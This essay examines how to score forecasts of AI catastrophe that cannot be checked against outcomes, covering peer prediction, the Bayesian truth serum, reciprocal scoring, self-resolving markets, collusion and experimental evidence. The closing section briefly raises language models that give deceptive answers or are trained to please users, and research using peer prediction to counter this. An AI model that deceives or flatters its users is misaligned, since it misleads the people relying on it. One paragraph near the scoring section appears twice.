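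Excluding people with conflicts of interest, or asking them to recuse themselves, works in medicine because plenty of doctors can judge a drug without being paid by its maker. In AI, many of the people who know most about unreleased models own shares in the companies that build them. A panel without them would have lost some useful forecasts in the past two years. Todd found that when company leaders predicted something within six months, readers would have done well to expect it within six to 18. Recusal makes more sense for the few people who choose the experts, write the questions and summarise the answers, since each has far more influence than a respondent.

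Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This would rule out a survey run by an AI company, but it doesn't cover a foundation with a strong view on AI risk. Their own report shows how hard independence is to achieve. They disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which human researchers then checked and revised. Readers can allow for this, but they can't tell whether it changed any of the conclusions.

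Surveys could most usefully disclose respondents' interests by asking whether they work for an AI company, own shares in one, or depend on grants from a funder concerned with AI risk, and then publishing the results for each group without naming anyone. The groups have to be narrow enough to separate different interests. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a study with 69 economists and a group of 52 "AI industry and policy experts". Results for the second group would combine people who sell AI with people who may want to regulate it.

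Readers could worry less about conflicts of interest if the groups agreed, but the reason for any disagreement would still be unclear. Shareholders might forecast faster progress because they gain from saying so, because they have seen better models, or because they bought shares after becoming convinced. Readers may also correct too little for a conflict they know about, as investors did when banks recommended the shares of their own clients. Disclosure also provides no information about the 85% of researchers who never answered.

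## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked against an outcome

Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, so ordinary scoring gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk. A score due in 2100 would also come too late to motivate most of them. A flat fee would remove the reason to lie, but it would also remove the reason to put in any effort. The alternative is peer prediction, which scores each report against other people's reports, so the organiser can pay forecasters within days instead of waiting for the outcome.

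A flat fee would remove forecasters' incentive to lie, but also their incentive to do any work. The alternative is peer prediction, which scores each report against other people's reports. The organiser can then pay forecasters within days, instead of waiting for an outcome they may not live to see.

The crudest way to score forecasts that cannot be checked is to pay people for agreeing with each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a game in which two players see the same picture and earn points if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Forecasters paid to agree about AI risk would likewise report whichever number they thought most popular. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for payments that reward people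 for reporting their private knowledge.

Lehmann advises against all such payments when the truth is available. Even a small chance of checking an answer is enough to make honest answers pay best under a proper scoring rule, though nobody can arrange such a check for extinction. Suppose a funder asks experts whether each of ten AI safety experiments would give the same result if repeated, and then repeats one chosen at random. If the funder pays the experts by a proper scoring rule on that one experiment, they maximize their expected payment by answering honestly about all ten.

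### Predicting another reviewer's opinion

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a way to pay product reviewers. The organiser asks a reviewer for an opinion, works out what it implies about the next reviewer's opinion, and scores that forecast against the next reviewer's report.

Suppose two researchers separately examine a plan for controlling superintelligent AI, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound plan reassures a researcher 85% of the time and an unsound one 45% of the time, so a researcher comes away reassured 65% of the time overall. (These are the figures Miller and colleagues use for a product.) By Bayes' rule, a reassured researcher should put the chance that the other is also reassured at

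(0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45²) / 0.65 = 71%.

For a worried researcher, the same calculation gives 54%. The researchers needn't do this arithmetic, because if one says "worried", the organiser enters a forecast of 54% that the other will say "reassured". The organiser then applies the logarithmic score, where higher is better.

| Researcher's true opinion | Expected score for saying "reassured" | Expected score for saying "worried" |
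|---|---|---|
| Reassured | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Worried | −0.76 | −0.69 |

The honest answer scores better in both rows if the other researcher is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither researcher gains by changing their answer alone. A simple payment for agreement would have failed here, because even a worried researcher thinks the other was probably reassured.

But always saying "reassured", whatever they think, is also an equilibrium for the two researchers. Each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time. A worried researcher who told the truth instead would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. If both were honest, they would average −0.63, which is also lower than −0.34. If both always said "worried", each would score only −0.77.

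With at least three reviewers, the organiser can make the payments add up to zero, so the reviewers cannot all earn more by coordinating their answers. Everyone giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, but it no longer pays more than honest reporting.

The method also requires the organiser to know how often sound plans reassure people and how often unsound ones do. A review website can estimate these rates from thousands of past ratings, but there is no record of plans for controlling superintelligence and how they turned out. Miller and colleagues suggest also asking reviewers for their background beliefs, which demands much more of them.

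### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a method that doesn't require the organiser to know these figures. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

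Suppose ten researchers say whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Four say yes, and each predicts that 40% will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 20% will.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26.4% | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71.3% | −0.17 |

The full method also scores the predictions. The four who said yes predicted the result exactly and lose nothing. The six who said no lose another 0.10 each, which brings each of their totals to −0.28. All ten totals add up to zero.

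Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why the method rewards honesty. A worried researcher thinks that 40% will say yes but expects unworried colleagues to predict a lower share. The average prediction would then be below 40%, so yes would be more common than predicted and score well. An unworried researcher expects 80% to say no and, by the same reasoning, expects no to be more common than predicted. Both expect their honest answer to score best, whether or not they think they are in the majority.

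The Bayesian truth serum works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and experiments suggest that they do. In one that Weaver and Prelec describe, students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing than unwilling students did. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium also assumes a large survey in which everyone who gives the same answer makes the same predictions, but real respondents don't. Weaver and Prelec also accept that the method has other equilibria.

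### Reciprocal scoring

Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into groups that can't communicate, and forecasters earn more the closer their forecasts are to another group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully can best predict that group's answer by researching carefully themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

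Other answers can also be Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all forecast the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so each answer is an equilibrium. If the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

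That solution assumes that all forecasters who put in the effort reach the same estimate, which is doubtful for AI extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of discussion.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had recommended the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* because ordinary tournaments give feedback on existential risks too slowly. Participants gave their own probabilities and, separately, predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone who believed 20% but expected others to say 3% could therefore report both numbers, whereas the method's original design allows only one. But the organisers could score only the predictions about other people, so they had to take participants' own probabilities for 2100 on trust.

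### Markets that settle on the last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last report, r, then takes the place of the outcome, and a trader who moved the forecast from p to q earns

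r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a market's forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 stands at 5% and a researcher moves it to 10%. The researcher earns 0.036 units if the market closes at 12% and loses 0.017 units if it closes at 5%. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

Honesty is the researcher's best strategy only if the last trader knows what the researcher knows and a good deal more. The last trader learns the researcher's view from the list of forecasts. If that trader knew little else, the researcher could largely decide the final forecast by lying. The researcher would then gain by pretending to be more certain, because two confident forecasts that roughly agree score higher than two uncertain ones.

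A false report has little effect if many people with their own evidence trade between that report and the final forecast. The researcher should then expect the final forecast to equal their current belief on average, because if they expected it to be higher, their current belief would already be higher. Their best strategy is therefore to report that belief honestly.

Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later traders are needed to limit the effect of a lie. Suppose each trader has independent evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. With 45 later traders, a lie can't shift the researcher's expectation of the final forecast by more than one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the same limit requires 149 later traders. These are worst-case figures, so a real market might need fewer.

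Because the market stops at a random point, traders can't know who will be last. Otherwise, someone could wait until the end and set the answer, much as some traders pushed Bitcoin's price in the final seconds of Polymarket's contracts. This protection depends on each person trading only once, because a trader with fifty accounts would be much more likely to be last.

This market also gives people less reason to agree on an uninformative answer. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, everyone earns zero because nobody has improved on it.

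### Shared mistakes and published numbers

Peer prediction can't detect a mistake that everyone shares, because each person's report seems to confirm the others'. In Karger and colleagues' coronavirus trial, for example, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring in August 2020 to estimate how many Americans would die that year and the next, with and without various new policies. The teams never communicated, but they ranked 13 policy options by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order (correlation 0.83).

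Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 without new policies was about 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Later research supported parts of the policy ranking, such as ranking a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low, but gave little support for ranking stay-at-home orders high.

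A number that everyone has read causes a different problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk of extinction from AI is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 5%, because that was the median in the AI Impacts survey. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight a, and the organiser pays for closeness to the others with weight b. The best report is

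(a × 20% + b × 5%)/(a + b).

If the weights are equal, the forecaster reports 12.5%. If the organiser triples the prize, the report falls to 8.75%. The bigger prize moves the report towards the published number, whereas under the Brier score it would move the report closer to what the forecaster believes. Karger and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that forecasters start with no shared opinion and have unbiased evidence, so each expects the others to agree with them on average.

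Published results can remove the truth serum's incentive to answer honestly, even though it doesn't favour the popular answer. If everyone has read that 40% of researchers say yes, they will all predict 40%, whatever their own view. If the share is still 40%, both answers score ln 1, which is zero, so respondents score the same whether or not they lie. If an organiser repeats a survey and publishes each result, respondents would gradually learn to predict one another's answers.

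Forecasters with private information face a similar difficulty under reciprocal scoring, because the other group may not have that information. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams find most things. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, and anyone who finds it shares it, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. A 10% chance may be realistic for an article in an obscure language, but for a secret test result at an AI company, the chance might be 0.1% per person. The team would then miss the result 95% of the time, so a forecaster who knew it would score better by ignoring it.

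Self-resolving markets handle private information better, because later traders see earlier reports and can respond to them. But these markets need many traders with independent evidence, and people who forecast AI mostly read the same research. If the 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' general AI question are equivalent to only ten independent ones, a market on AI extinction may never have the equivalent of 45 independent traders.

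### Collusion and outside interests

A large enough payment can outweigh an outside interest, as it can under the Brier score. In the control plan example, a worried researcher who falsely says "reassured" loses 0.07 points. If the researcher owns shares that make a reassuring verdict worth $1,000, the organiser has to pay about $14,500 per point to make honesty the better choice. But bigger payments also make collusion more profitable. At that rate, two researchers who agreed to always say "reassured" would each make about $4,200 more than by being honest, unless the organiser made the payments add up to zero.

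Dishonest people can also give honest ones a reason to lie. If more than about 20% of the other reviewers say "reassured" whatever they think, a worried reviewer who knows this can expect a better score by saying it too. Each reviewer who does so strengthens the incentive for the rest. When an organiser instead scores forecasts against an outcome with a proper scoring rule, other people's lies don't affect anyone's best report.

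The truth serum rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so a group can raise its scores by secretly agreeing on an answer. Suppose two of the six researchers who would have said no agree to say yes instead, and correctly predict that 60% of answers will be yes. The average prediction for yes is only 33%, so the two score +0.60 each, compared with −0.28 if they had answered honestly. The survey results also show a false majority for yes. In a survey of a thousand people, the group would have to be much larger to have the same effect.

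A manipulator may not lose money in a self-resolving market. Suppose the right probability of extinction from AI is 5%, and someone with an outside interest pushes the forecast to 20%. The manipulator would expect to lose 0.09 units in a market that paid on the real outcome. But if the market settles on its last report, and later traders have reversed only half of the change, it closes at 12.5% and the manipulator gains 0.02 units. Later traders could easily leave that much of the change in place, because in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, more than half the effect of their random trades remained after 60 days.

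Organisers have several partial defences. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's reference reviewer at random after the reports are in, so that colluders can't be sure of being matched. They also suggest consulting an outside expert when the pattern of answers looks suspicious, but no expert knows the answer to questions about extinction. Karger and colleagues propose keeping team membership secret, using more than two teams and having judges grade the forecasters' explanations. Srinivasan and colleagues propose averaging several final reports or putting trusted people at the end of the market. Trusted people would help a good deal, but both sides of the AI risk debate would have to accept them.

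### Whether people answer more honestly

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concluded that the evidence for them was limited and generally weak, and that nobody should rely on them yet in science, policy or business. Most of the methods are too complicated for respondents to understand, so respondents can't act on the incentives they create. The best individual trials are more encouraging, though.

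Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of 72 names and terms and asked which they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of them, so anyone who claimed to know one was lying or careless. They told some participants that honest answers would tend to score higher under the truth serum and that the top third of scorers would win $25. Others had a one-in-three chance of $25 whatever they answered. Within each group, some also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

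The ten-cent payment led people in the comparison group to claim more items, both real and invented. People scored with the truth serum claimed fewer invented items than the comparison group, even when they earned ten cents for each one, and recognised about as many real items. They also took almost a minute longer to complete the questionnaire.

Participants may have been responding to the promise that honesty would pay, not to the formula. A further experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because when Weaver and Prelec paid people by the formula without explaining it, those people claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to sign a solemn oath. Even so, someone who claims to know an invented name knows they made it up or guessed, whereas a researcher may sincerely not know whether their probability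 of AI catastrophe is 5% or 15%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on forecasts. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, ten questions about the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new coronavirus cases in India. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which differed in how five $100 prizes would be awarded. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions. The errors in the table are in standard deviations relative to the average of the group whose accuracy didn't matter, so lower is better.

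| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People rewarded for matching the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. Their best guesses were about as good as those of people scored against the outcome, but their full range of forecasts, from low estimate to high, was slightly worse.

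This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate effort, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI extinction. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of experts, not those of a second group like their own. They had also read that the best way to match the panel was to be as accurate as possible. They didn't know what the panel would say, and often guessed badly. For new cases in India, their median was about 122,000 and the panel's was about 75,000. People who can't guess the reference forecast have little choice but to give their own best estimate. On AI risk, many likely panel members have published their views, so forecasters could use those to guess the panel's forecast and report that instead.

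In the coronavirus trial, skilled forecasters predicted the answers of people like themselves, and an anonymous survey afterwards asked whether they had reported honestly. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true beliefs by 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it inaccurate. Four had adjusted for a bias they expected in the other team, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked. The theory predicts all three of these reasons for misreporting.

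Lehmann also describes a 2025 study led by Pavel Atanasov on forecasting unlikely events. Scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made them significantly more accurate than not scoring them, and about as accurate as scoring them with the Brier score. This is promising for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which most forecasters consider unlikely. But the researchers could check the forecasts in the study only because the events were observable.

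### AI models as reference forecasters

Most of these methods need a second group of people for comparison, and AI models could replace that group. A model can produce hundreds of forecasts cheaply, owns no shares, and can't coordinate its answers with a friend on another team. An organiser could also keep it from seeing the participants' answers.

The obvious weakness is that participants can consult the same model. Someone paid to match a model's forecast of AI catastrophe would do best to ask it the question several times and report the average, which tells the organiser nothing they couldn't have learned by querying the model themselves. If leading models make similar errors, as Spiro's results suggest, keeping the choice of model secret would help only a little, and using several models might not correct a shared bias. Companies that build the models also have an interest in the models'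 forecasts of AI risk.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on difficult tasks where reliable human supervision is unavailable. Their method rewards honest and informative answers over deceptive ones without requiring a known right answer. Their paper doesn't address forecasts of AI risk, but a forecasting model trained this way might be a better reference than one trained to please its users. To find out, researchers could repeat Karger and colleagues' experiment on short-term AI questions, with a model in place of the superforecasters. They would also have to let participants use the model, since people forecasting AI risk outside the laboratory certainly would.
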